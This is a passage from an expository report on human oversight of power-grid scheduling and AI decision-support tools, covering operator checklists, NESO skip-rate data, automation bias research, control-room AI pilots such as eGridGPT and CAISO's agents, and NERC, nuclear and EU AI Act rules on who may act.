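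The model's omissions only partly justify having an operator check each schedule. A planner studying last week's voltages could also notice an omission, and would have more time than an operator with ten minutes to approve a schedule. Software can help too, for example by running a full voltage study of each proposed schedule and flagging any day with unusually few voltage-controlling units. Once people understand a recurring omission, adding the missing factor to the model is safer than relying on each shift to remember it. Human checks remain most useful for factors nobody has yet modelled and for facts that may last only a day, such as a pump that has started to vibrate.

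They are also more useful early. A replacement unit that took an hour and a half to start was a realistic option at 9:00, and even at 10:30, when the voltage began to swing, but by 12:26 it was too late. According to the timeline in the Spanish government's report, the final voltage rise began only 90 seconds before the blackout.

### A checklist for a proposed schedule

An operator reviewing a gas, nuclear and wind schedule could work through these checks while there is still time to start another unit:

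1. **Lines:** Check the flows in the windiest hours, then again with each important line or power station out of service.
2. **Voltage:** Count the units that can control voltage in each area, especially when demand is low and lines are lightly loaded. Remove one and find out how long its replacement would take to start.
3. **Actual response:** Look up how those units responded the last time the voltage was high. If they did not absorb enough reactive power, don't count them in full.
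4. **Inertia:** Check the total for the whole grid and for any region that a fault could cut off.
5. **Reactors:** Ask each plant for today's minimum output, permitted power changes and planned tests. Before agreeing to a stop, confirm when the reactor can return and whether the local network needs it.
6. **Gas:** Confirm that each plant has bought its gas and that the pressure will last through the evening peak. Treat plants on the same pipeline as a group that can fail together.
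7. **Recent faults:** Ask about failed starts, alarms and temporary repairs since the unit last ran. Start a doubtful unit early if a failure would leave demand unserved.
8. **Unusual values:** Compare the schedule with the past year. If it has the fewest conventional units or the most wind so far, ask for a full network study.
9. **Changes:** Record the reason for every override and when it should end, so that modellers can add a constraint if the same problem returns.

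## When operators' changes help and when they add cost

A checklist helps only if operators have time to act on what they find and their changes improve results on balance. Great Britain is a good place to test both conditions because NESO publishes data on skips, which occur when its control room uses a more expensive unit although a cheaper one is available.

### How NESO counts skips

NESO balances the grid by accepting offers from units to raise their output and bids to lower it. LCP Delta, the consultancy that designed the skip rate measure for NESO, gives a simple example in its *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024). The control room needs four equal blocks of extra power and has eight offers, priced from 50 to 120 pounds per megawatt-hour in steps of 10. It accepts the offers at 60, 70, 90 and 110 pounds. The four cheapest are at 50, 60, 70 and 80 pounds, so it skips two of the four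 it should have used, which is a skip rate of 50 per cent. If each block is 1 MWh, the control room pays 330 pounds instead of 260.

The skip rate depends heavily on how it is defined. An older method counted every unused offer that was cheaper than the most expensive accepted one, even if the system didn't need that much power. The skip rate for offers in 2023 was 87 per cent by that method and 71 per cent by LCP Delta's. It falls to 48 per cent if the calculation also leaves out reversals of earlier instructions and units that need more than half an hour's notice.

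Most of the evidence in these data concerns gas plants, batteries and pumped storage. British reactors do not actively participate in this market, so the skip rate contains no evidence about changes to nuclear schedules. Wind farms appear in the data only when NESO wants less output.

A skip is also different from an override, because NESO identifies skips by comparing its instructions with a list in price order, not with what the software recommended at the time. An operator can therefore cause a skip by following poor advice from the software, or avoid one by overriding it.

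### Skips that save money

NESO removes many unavoidable skips, such as those needed to protect lines or control voltage, before it calculates the rate. But it assesses each five-minute period separately, so the rate still includes some choices that make sense over a whole day. For example, NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* confirms that saving a battery's charge for the evening peak counts as a skip.

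Choosing the cheapest option in each half-hour can cost more overall when a battery is behind a full transmission line. Suppose the line is full for four hours, and a 50 MW battery with one hour of charge is due to export. NESO can pay the battery's owner 20 pounds per megawatt-hour not to export, or pay a wind farm 60 pounds per megawatt-hour to make room for it. Paying the battery's owner is cheaper in every half-hour, but the battery stays charged and is due to export again in the next one, so NESO has to pay again. Over the four hours this costs 4,000 pounds, while turning the wind farm down for one hour as the battery empties costs 3,000.

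NESO calls this pattern "repetitive re-trading" and accepts that its engineers may skip a battery to avoid it. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on how to treat such batteries. The options include limiting how often a battery can be dispatched during a constraint and using generators first. Either of these would replace the judgement of individual engineers with a common rule.

### The trend and the cost

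Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports that NESO's skip rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December. The rate for batteries fell less, from 47 to 42 per cent. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the average rate fell from 49 to 38 per cent for batteries and from 59 to 49 per cent for pumped storage. It also reports that the rate for all technologies was "9% lower", but it's unclear whether this means per cent or percentage points, and therefore whether NESO met its target of 30 per cent. NESO thinks the lowest achievable rate is about 21 per cent.

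NESO attributes the fall in 2025 partly to the Open Balancing Platform, software that can send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small units with one command. Operators also have a new tool that shows the skip rate in almost real time and suggests which units to use next. These changes overlapped, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, assessed NESO's performance for the year to March 2026 in *End-scheme assessment of NESO’s BP3 performance* (2026). It credited NESO with publishing better data but concluded that NESO did not fully meet expectations on skips, which were still numerous and affected some technologies much more than others.

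NESO estimates that energy skips, which occur in actions taken only to match supply and demand, cost 2.9 million pounds a month. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) independently reproduced the calculation and found a total of 26.6 million pounds for January to September 2025. That is about 35 million pounds a year, or a little over a pound per British household. For comparison, NESO reports that its other schemes to reduce balancing costs saved 514 million pounds in the year to March 2026, although Ofgem found limited evidence for that figure.

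The estimate is probably too high for the skips it covers, because it assumes the control room knew exactly how much power it would need and ignores how much charge each battery had left. Limiting batteries to two full cycles a day in the calculation reduces the cost by about 10 per cent, and limiting them to one reduces it by about 25 per cent. But the estimate also leaves out actions taken to relieve transmission constraints or keep the system secure. LCP Delta considers this a major omission, so the total cost of skips could be well above 35 million pounds a year.

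Battery developers complained in 2024 that NESO was ignoring batteries in favour of expensive gas plants. LCP Delta's figures only partly support this. Over the nine months, skips raised balancing revenue by £4.1 million for small gas plants and £1.4 million for simple-cycle turbines, but cut it by £11.2 million for combined-cycle plants. Pumped storage gained the most, at £15.6 million. Batteries lost £6.5 million on offers and gained £8.4 million on bids.

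### What causes the skips

NESO tested 25 possible causes, with help from the consultancy Baringa, and published the results in July 2026. The table lists the main ones from NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*.

| Possible cause | Effect | NESO's conclusion or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Units held for frequency response | strong | a fault in the measuring method, since corrected |
| Units contracted to provide reserve | strong | take these volumes into account in future |
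| Division of units into zones | strong | monitor as new systems arrive |
| Errors in wind forecasts | moderate | investigate further, because the relationship is not linear |
| Dispatch software, old and new | moderate | monitor the effect of updates |
| Lost data links to units | moderate | measurable effect |
| Spare capacity kept for the peak | moderate | clear for some units |
| Errors in demand forecasts | weak | no measurable relationship |
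| Difficult system conditions | weak | no measurable relationship |
| Individual operators' discretion | weak | minor relationship, with clear limitations |

A strong effect changes the skip rate by more than 2 per cent, involves more than 5 per cent of the skipped or out-of-order volume, or has a correlation above 0.7. The limits for a weak effect are 0.5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.3. NESO uses judgement when these tests disagree.

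Skips can arise from the use of zones, without anyone making a bad choice. The control room groups units into zones such as North, South, Wind and Battery to manage the workload and suit its dispatch software. Suppose the system needs 200 MW more and the operators split it equally between North and Battery. The cheapest offer in the North zone is a gas plant at 90 pounds per megawatt-hour, while the Battery zone has 200 MW available at 70. The operators follow the price order within each zone, but they still skip 100 MW of battery power and pay an extra 2,000 pounds an hour.

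NESO rates the effect of individual discretion on skips as weak, based on whether skips varied with who was on shift and how experienced they were. That comparison can't detect a costly habit that every operator shares. NESO gives higher ratings to two other human decisions, with a moderate effect for keeping spare capacity for the peak and a strong effect for dividing units into zones.

The link was also moderate rather than weak for operators with fewer shifts in the data. These operators may have caused more skips because they were less experienced, or their results may be noisier because a few unusual days affect a short record more.

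Some of the relationships NESO found may also be due to chance. It examined more than 420 variables, counting delayed versions of the same ones. If none had a real effect, about 21 would still pass a standard 5 per cent significance test. Many of the relationships were intermittent or contradictory, and NESO's attempt to model all the causes together was inconclusive.

NESO had to infer causes from statistics because it has no central record of why operators made each choice. In an earlier project, NESO decided that examining decisions directly would take too much time and money. It planned instead to train models to predict the control room's instructions and then identify which factors most influenced the predictions. This method can show that operators tend to skip batteries before the evening peak, but not whether skipping them was the right decision.

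The volume of instructions also limits how far operators can apply their knowledge in time. The control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, an average of almost five a minute. No one can weigh each of these against what they know about the plant. Operators have to apply their knowledge to slower decisions, such as how much reserve to hold or whether to start another gas plant before the evening.

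The British data therefore give little reason to blame individual operators for most of the extra cost. But they don't show that operators' judgement saves money either, because NESO measures departures from the price order and not their full consequences.

### From optimisation software to machine learning

NESO's dispatch advice comes largely from optimisation software. Some of the software's problems would affect a learned scheduler just as much. Dividing units into zones raises costs whatever method the software uses to choose within each zone, and a wrong wind forecast leads to worse schedules from both kinds of program.

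The dispatch software returns the best answer it finds within a time limit, so it can leave out a cheap unit simply because time ran out. NESO's *Dispatch Decision Intelligence* (2025) describes a way to identify such units. A faster method could solve this problem, but the same paper reports a disappointing attempt to speed up the solver by starting from the previous five-minute solution. This brought a minor improvement in 48 per cent of cases, needed complex processing in another 16 per cent, and made the solver slightly slower in the rest. The large speed-ups in research on day-ahead schedules may not carry over to a control room's five-minute dispatch.

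Operators' experience of when to distrust the software is the least likely to carry over to a learned scheduler. A solver with a missing constraint tends to make the same mistake whenever that constraint matters, so operators can learn to expect it. A learned scheduler can also fail because current conditions differ from its training data, and its output may still look normal. Operators would have to learn how the new system fails before they could override it as effectively as the old one.

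### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a control room, approving a schedule may take one click, while changing it may take several phone calls and a written explanation.

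People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and each costs 50,000 dollars if nobody corrects it. An operator catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 3 per cent of the good ones, at a cost of 2,000 dollars each. The ten good overrides save 500,000 dollars and the 29 unnecessary ones cost 58,000, so checking saves 442,000 dollars overall, even though about three-quarters of the overrides are mistakes.

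Now suppose better software makes only two mistakes per 1,000 recommendations. If the operator behaves as before, one good override saves 50,000 dollars and 30 unnecessary ones cost 60,000, so the overrides add 10,000 dollars to costs. Operators therefore have to override more selectively as the software improves, unless its remaining mistakes are much more expensive than the old ones. That may well be the case in a power system, where a single blackout can cost more than years of small savings.

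Studies of the general public probably overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. (Its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact count is uncertain.) Five of the studies that found the bias tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the studies in which experts did a task from their real work, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none.

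Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that participants from the US Military Academy had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. Grid operators are also trained to make decisions under pressure, but they may see the same software give good advice thousands of times before it fails, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

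Pathologists offer a clear way to measure the bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers counted the cases in which an expert was right at first and changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice. They also measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

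$$\text{reliance}=\frac{|\text{final}-\text{first}|}{|\text{final}-\text{advice}|+|\text{final}-\text{first}|}$$

If an operator first wants 400 MW of reserve, sees a recommendation of 200 MW and settles on 250 MW, they have moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation, so their reliance is 0.75. Whether high reliance is good or bad depends on whether the recommendation is right, so researchers have to test both right and wrong recommendations.

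### Tests with grid operators

The most relevant recent trial took place in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch system operator. TenneT's GridOptions tool looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and suggests several ways to relieve them, mainly by switching connections at substations. It shows evidence for and against each option. Unlike a scheduler, it does not decide which plants run. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it.

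Each operator did 11 small tasks. Four completed them without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69. Three operators then did some larger tasks and rated their workload as minimal, but the researchers had chosen two of these three because they had done so well on the small tasks.

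These results show that experienced operators can use the tool, but not that it improves decisions, because the trial had no comparison group and the operators never received poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues, some of whom work for TenneT, suggest testing poor advice next, and note that a busier or more stressful shift could give different results.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) has a stronger design for isolating the effect of AI support. Its 92 participants, divided into four groups of 23, handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of help, and only one group had an AI system. But most participants were chemical engineering students, and the average age was 25. A similar trial with grid or reactor operators would be more informative about scheduling.

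Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, show what such a trial could measure. Their pilot had only one participant, so its value lies in the method. They record how long the operator takes, how many changes the operator makes to the grid, and how far equipment remains outside its limits afterwards. They measure trust with a questionnaire, and workload with another questionnaire and a chest sensor that tracks heartbeats, because the time between heartbeats varies less when people are under mental strain. They point out that there is often more than one good way to prevent an overload, so an operator who departs from the recommendation isn't necessarily wrong.

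### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing operators the reasons for a recommendation, along with alternatives, has the most practical support so far. GridOptions does this in a working control room, and its users found it easy to use. NESO has developed a method that checks a unit's price, ramp rate and limits, and lists in a table why the unit was dispatched. The explanations are harder to interpret when a choice at noon depends on conditions that evening, as it often does for a gas plant with a long minimum running time. Neither project has shown that explanations help operators catch bad advice.

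People may like an explanation without trusting the software any more or less. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) reports a survey on software for avoiding collisions at sea. Participants' ratings of the explanations varied with the scenario, but their trust stayed about the same.

The case for showing operators the uncertainty in a forecast is so far mainly theoretical. NESO has developed a display of how much spare power is available at different prices, which would help an operator judge whether the system could cope with a sudden drop in wind. NESO has not quantified the benefit. Operators would probably soon ignore an uncertainty warning that appeared every hour, so it should appear only when the plausible range of forecasts would change the schedule.

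Recording why operators override advice takes little effort. If NESO had done so, it could have checked many of its 25 hypotheses directly. Operators can't write an explanation five times a minute, so the software should prompt them only for large or expensive changes and offer a short list of reasons, such as voltage, fuel supply or a suspected fault. Asking for too much would make overriding advice harder than accepting it, and people in the 2,784-person experiment corrected fewer errors when that was the case.

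Practice without the tool is meant to prevent loss of skill. Participants in the maritime survey worried about losing expertise, but a survey of attitudes doesn't measure whether they have lost any. The concern is still reasonable. If two in 1,000 recommendations are wrong and an operator reviews 20 per shift, the operator will see a wrong one about once every 25 shifts, while a simulator can present several in an afternoon.

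Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes simulator training at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and a way to score it. Researchers compare the steps an operator takes after a fault with the best sequence:

$$\text{content accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct steps taken}}{\text{correct steps taken}+\text{extra steps}+\text{missed steps}}$$

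An operator who takes four of the five correct steps and one unnecessary step scores about 0.67. A second score measures whether the steps were in the right order. Operators could take the same test with good advice, bad advice and no advice, and repeat it every year to check for any loss of skill. The laboratory also offers training in which staff learn where a model tends to fail by studying examples it classified correctly and incorrectly.

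On present evidence, a utility should start by recording overrides, because this costs little and provides the data for judging other measures. Explanations and simulator practice are worth adding, but the utility should test them with deliberately wrong recommendations before relying on them.

### What an override is worth

The value of an override is the difference between what the software's schedule would have cost and what the operator's schedule did cost, under the conditions that actually occurred:

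$$V=C(\text{software's schedule},\omega)-C(\text{operator's schedule},\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the actual wind, demand and equipment failures, and $C$ includes unserved energy. If $V$ is positive, the override helped.

A single result is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. In the three-block day with a wind forecast of 600 MW, the software leaves the gas plant off during the day. An operator who keeps it on spends an extra 102,400 dollars but avoids a loss of about 1.25 million if the wind falls 100 MW short for an hour. If the chance of that shortfall is 10 per cent, keeping the plant on for 100 such days would cost 10.2 million dollars and avoid losses of 12.5 million on average, a net saving of 2.3 million, even though about 90 of the overrides would turn out to be unnecessary.

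An evaluator might have records for only 20 such days. Over those days, the overrides save money overall only if the wind falls short at least twice, and there is a 39 per cent chance that it won't. A manager who judged operators on that record could easily discourage a habit that saves money on average. A fairer test uses the forecasts and plant reports available at the time to calculate each schedule's average cost over the range of likely outcomes.

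When an operator changes the software's schedule, the original never runs, so evaluators have to simulate it to make a comparison. The simulation may omit the same things as the scheduling model. If an operator keeps a gas plant on to control voltage, for example, a model that leaves out voltage will show only the extra fuel cost. The comparison becomes more misleading when the operator has a better reason to distrust the model. Evaluators need a more detailed network model than the scheduler uses, and records of any faults the operator knew about.

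An override also changes what happens next. Using a battery now leaves it with less charge later, and different instructions can change the prices plant owners offer. LCP Delta lists these effects among the limits of NESO's cost estimate and can't say whether they make the estimate too high or too low.

Comparing days with overrides to days without them doesn't show whether overrides save money, because operators intervene more on difficult days. If overrides are most common in storms, costs will be higher on days with overrides even if every override saves money.

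The usual solution is to randomise, but a system operator can't ignore a warning about a gas plant as an experiment. It could randomise low-risk choices, such as which of two similar batteries to use first, and study the dangerous ones in a simulator. Even then, operators will remember earlier advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) deals with experiments in which people see an algorithm's advice many times. A bad recommendation on Monday may make an operator reject a good one on Tuesday, so it can be better to randomise whole shifts or teams than single decisions.

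## Who has the final say, in practice and in law

An operator can override a recommendation only if the software waits for an answer. Some programs wait for hours, some for a minute and some not at all.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the person does | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI informs | forecasts, sorts alarms, answers questions | decides what to do | as long as the decision allows |
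| AI recommends | proposes a schedule or action and waits | approves, changes or rejects it | hours for a day-ahead schedule, a minute or two for a five-minute dispatch |
| AI acts unless stopped | announces an action and carries it out after a set delay | watches and can cancel | the length of the delay |
| AI acts alone | carries out the action at once | sets limits beforehand, reviews afterwards, can switch it off | none for a single action |

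A utility can use all four on the same day. Which one applies depends on how the control room works in practice, even if the manual describes something else. If operators approve recommendations without time to read them, the software is in practice acting alone.

### Machines that already act alone

Automatic control adjusted power plants long before anyone applied machine learning to grids. A protection relay disconnects a faulty line in about a tenth of a second, and a turbine's governor starts to change its output as soon as the frequency moves. Automatic generation control then sends new targets to selected plants every few seconds. In North America, it works from the area control error, which, leaving out a small correction for metering, is

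$$\text{ACE}=(P_{\text{actual}}-P_{\text{scheduled}})-10B\,(f_{\text{actual}}-f_{\text{scheduled}})$$

Here $P$ is the net power flowing out of the area and $f$ is the frequency. $B$ is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that sets how strongly the area should respond when the frequency is off. Suppose an area exports 980 MW instead of 1,000, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and $B$ is −100. The error is −40 MW, so the program signals the area's plants to generate 40 MW more.

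No operator approves that request, but operators choose which units take part and how far each may move, and they can suspend the program. This is acceptable because the formula has only a few inputs and a fault can move each unit only within its range. A learned scheduler that starts and stops whole plants could do far more damage with one mistake, and engineers can't test it on every combination of inputs. The case for human approval therefore depends more on the potential damage and the limits of testing than on speed.

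### Approving a dispatch every five minutes

PJM's dispatchers approve one solution for the whole system, not each instruction in it. If a solution changed the output of 200 units, reading it at three seconds per unit would take ten minutes, but the next solution would arrive after five. NESO's control room took almost five balancing actions a minute in June 2026, which leaves about 13 seconds for each.

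At that pace, a dispatcher can check whether the total looks right, whether any line is overloaded and whether something has changed unexpectedly since the last solution, but not whether a particular gas plant has a faulty pump. To allow checks like that, the software has to separate routine instructions from unusual ones. It could, for example, move a running gas plant by up to 50 MW without approval but require approval before starting or stopping it. The people who set the 50 MW limit then make the important decision, and they can take days to make it.

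Under a countdown, an action goes ahead unless an operator objects in time. If an operator needs 90 seconds to check each action and eight notices arrive within ten minutes, the checks would take twelve minutes, so some actions will go ahead unchecked. This is most likely during a disturbance, when many notices arrive together.

### Tools in service, on trial and planned

PJM has no plans to hand control of the grid to AI. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), rules out autonomous operation and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". The one AI tool he describes as already in use, HyperQ, helps staff review companies' applications to connect new plants, for instance by checking whether an applicant has shown that it controls the site. Other possible uses he lists are better forecasts, coordination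 with gas pipelines and checks on how well plants follow their instructions.

California's system operator, CAISO, has gone further, using a group of AI agents to review requests to take power plants and transmission lines out of service, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. These requests determine which plants a scheduler has available. CAISO receives more than 500 a day for generation and 200 for transmission, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time a day, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. Every night the agents check more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. Staff reviewers see the evidence and make the decision. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, reports how fast the agents work but not how many problems they miss.

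Some of CAISO's agents are called "autonomous", meaning that they start an analysis without being asked. According to Khuhro, they monitor, analyse and advise, so the system belongs between informing and recommending.

In Texas, ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast battery charge and flexible demand, and these forecasts inform operators. A language model that would recommend emergency actions, such as cutting off customers, is only on ERCOT's list of possible uses. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because people find the models hard to interpret. It also says few of its staff are prepared to build machine-learning tools.

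EPRI has put an alarm assistant called aLLarMa online for anyone to test. An operator can ask it in plain English for all the voltage alarms at a substation. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions, so the tool has begun to advise operators as well as inform them. Another EPRI tool, Raphson, runs planning studies. It writes a scope of work, waits for an engineer to approve it, and then has agents run the simulations. The agents can act quite freely because a mistake in a simulation doesn't change a power plant's output.

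Outside the United States, TenneT's GridOptions recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines in a working control room, and the operator chooses. An operator uses NESO's Open Balancing Platform, which is mainly conventional optimisation, to send instructions in bulk. Australian work has concentrated on alarms. In a project for the national research agency CSIRO, EPRI trained a model to group alarms that belong to the same incident and built a language-model tool for searching them. *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from ISON, an international network of system operators, described AI decision support as still at the scoping research stage.

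The US Department of Energy is paying for more ambitious tools. Its Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). The department also funded eGridGPT, one of the most fully described designs for a control-room assistant. None of the AI tools described here starts a gas plant or changes a reactor's power by itself.

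### How eGridGPT checks its advice

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, developed eGridGPT as a language-model assistant for operators. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, set out a workflow of eleven steps, which come down to these:

1. The operator asks a question while measurements from the grid stream in.
2. The language model uses both to draft suggestions, which the operator can't see yet.
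3. A digital twin, meaning a simulation of the grid built from its network model and live data, tests the suggestions. Only the workable ones go forward.
4. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and the simulation runs again.
5. A filter removes suggestions that could cause a major disruption, such as disconnecting critical lines.
6. The operator reviews what is left and decides.

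Suppose an operator asks whether the three-block system can use 740 MW of wind at night. A language model that adds up supply and demand might return "yes". But the simulation would show 493 MW on a line that can carry 400 MW, so the answer would never reach the operator.

The assistant can also choose which simulations to run. In an example from *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an operator asks for a study of how the grid would behave just after a disturbance. The assistant writes a short program that collects the files and runs the study. If the result shows one failure leading to another, it writes a second program to test whether different plant outputs would prevent this.

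A simulation is reliable only if its model of the grid is accurate. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line that carries 58 MW according to its meter, although the switches at both ends appear to be open, so one of the readings must be wrong. If the digital twin relies on the switch readings, it will test every suggestion on a grid without that line. It can also be wrong about how plants behave. In Red Eléctrica's simulation of the Iberian blackout, the grid stayed up when plants controlled voltage as the rules required, so a digital twin that assumed they would comply could have approved that day's schedule.

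The published test of eGridGPT is much narrower than the design. Utilities often use different names for the same equipment in their control rooms and planning departments, and matching them by hand takes weeks. A small language model, Mistral 7B, matched them in about a minute, and a simulation using its matches gave results close to those from the control-room model. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether the assistant gives good advice. Choi and colleagues also plan to give eGridGPT the exam that human operators take, which would test its knowledge of procedures better than its judgement in an unprecedented situation.

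They leave the decision to a person because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and can't carry out its own suggestions. The second limitation could change. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a presentation by the director of the laboratory's power systems centre, gives fully automated coordination of eGridGPT and the digital twin as the next step. It also lists "automation especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room.

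In Kroposki's example, an alarm tool asks the operator three yes-or-no questions during a disturbance: whether to restart a data link, repeat a power-flow calculation, and redispatch the plants under automatic generation control. A wrong yes to either of the first two does little harm, but a wrong yes to the third changes the output of real plants with one keystroke. People readily accept automated advice when correcting it takes effort, so the tool should show the affected plants, the size of each change and the simulation result alongside the third question.

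### Reconstructing a decision afterwards

In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Utility Dive), Wilden (2026) reports that AI outputs which are uneven or impossible to audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is only one person's judgement, but it identifies a real weakness in the case for human approval, because a utility can't fairly blame or credit operators for approving something if it can't establish what they saw.

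With a solver, a utility can save the inputs, the settings and the version of the software, run the case again and usually get the same schedule. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may replace it, so the utility has to save the answer too. For a recommendation to leave a gas plant off, a full record would contain:

- the wind and demand forecasts, the plant limits and the time of each
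- the version of every model and solver involved
- the proposed schedule, any alternatives and the results of the checks
- what appeared on the operator's screen, and for how long
- the operator's decision and reason, and what the plant then did

The hardest part is explaining why the AI made a recommendation. Choi and colleagues suggest following the messages that AI agents send one another. Those messages show what each agent passed on, but the reasons a language model gives may not match the calculation that produced its answer. A utility can be more confident of a reason it can test, for example by raising the wind forecast and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

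Several of the designs include record-keeping. eGridGPT's logs would record the time of each entry and whether it came from the software or the operator, and EPRI lists decision auditing among its aims for Raphson. A Utility Dive article about AI that monitors utility networks for intruders suggests asking suppliers whether they can produce a complete audit trail for any decision in the past three years, and buyers of scheduling software could ask the same question.

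Records of approved recommendations don't show what the software missed. Khuhro says that keeping people involved provides a second line of defence, but reviewers who look only at flagged requests will never see an unflagged problem. Suppose CAISO's agents pass 650 requests a day, one of which has a serious fault. A reviewer who checks 65 at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Over 30 such days, the chance of finding at least one is about 96 per cent. Random checks are therefore unlikely to catch a particular error, but within a month they would probably show that the software makes such errors.

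### What binds a grid operator

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards are mandatory once FERC has approved them. They require the organisations that run the grid to keep it reliable, either by acting themselves or by issuing operating instructions. These organisations must staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified personnel. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and a plant must obey it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

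These standards put certified people in charge but don't require a person to approve every change in output. If they did, automatic generation control would be illegal. A system operator could probably let software adjust running plants within set limits and still comply, as long as its operators kept the authority and the means to intervene. Letting software issue emergency instructions by itself would be much harder to reconcile with the definition.

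NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations goes further and says that operators should have the final input. The paper is advisory, so a utility that ignored it would not break a standard. Choi and colleagues recommend that AI pass performance tests and independent audits before it is used in a control room, but this is not binding either.

State regulators can add their own rules. A binding order in New York requires utilities to list their uses of AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that regulators see the increasing use of AI to manage utilities as a new risk to critical infrastructure. The list could show regulators which AI tools only provide information and which can take action.

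### Who may change a reactor's power

Nuclear law is much more specific about who may act. US federal regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR, require reactor operators to hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They define a reactor's controls as the mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level". The licence conditions for today's US reactors allow only licensed operators to manipulate these controls, with a narrow exception for trainees and similar cases. Anyone using other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

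A system operator can therefore ask one of these plants to reduce its output, but the reactor operator makes the change. A scheduling program that moved the control rods directly would bypass the person in charge under the rules. Equipment inside the plant can still act automatically, and protection systems shut a reactor down without operator action.

Part 53, a newer set of rules that a company can choose for a new plant, leaves more room for automation. According to the eCFR, it allows load following if there is a way to immediately refuse any demand that would challenge safe operation or that the equipment can't meet. One option is an automatic protection system with especially cautious settings, which could let a grid signal change the reactor's power without a person approving each step. The rules also require an operator to be monitoring the plant whenever someone uses equipment, other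 than the controls, that may affect the reactor's power.

The software that rejects a demand needs only a few reliable measurements and fixed limits, much like a protection relay. An AI scheduler could send it a bad request without endangering the reactor, though the rejection might leave the grid short of the planned change in output.

Large reactors can change power automatically too, as they do in France. EDF's reactors provide frequency control partly in response to a signal from RTE, while larger reductions go through the plant's operators. US practice differs because of regulation and how the plants were designed and used, so the difference isn't evidence that US reactors are physically unable to follow a signal.

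### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it may not cover ordinary scheduling. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A model that warns of a dangerous overload could well qualify, but one that only finds a cheaper combination of gas plants is a doubtful case. Anyone responsible for a tool that does both would need legal advice.

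A conventional solver probably falls outside the Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, some software that speeds up established optimisation methods does not count as AI. A company might argue that this exclusion also covers a learned scheduler that works with a solver. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and the argument would be weaker for a model that proposed a whole schedule by itself.

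The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The people overseeing the system also have to be aware of automation bias. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every output, so software that acts unless stopped could comply if the operator had a realistic chance to stop it.

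These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in the EU's "digital omnibus" postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. European system operators therefore have a year before the duties apply, although buying and testing control-room software can easily take longer.

### The case for more automation

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. In the last 90 seconds before the Iberian blackout, operators working by hand were too slow to connect the remaining coils, though automatic switches could have done so.

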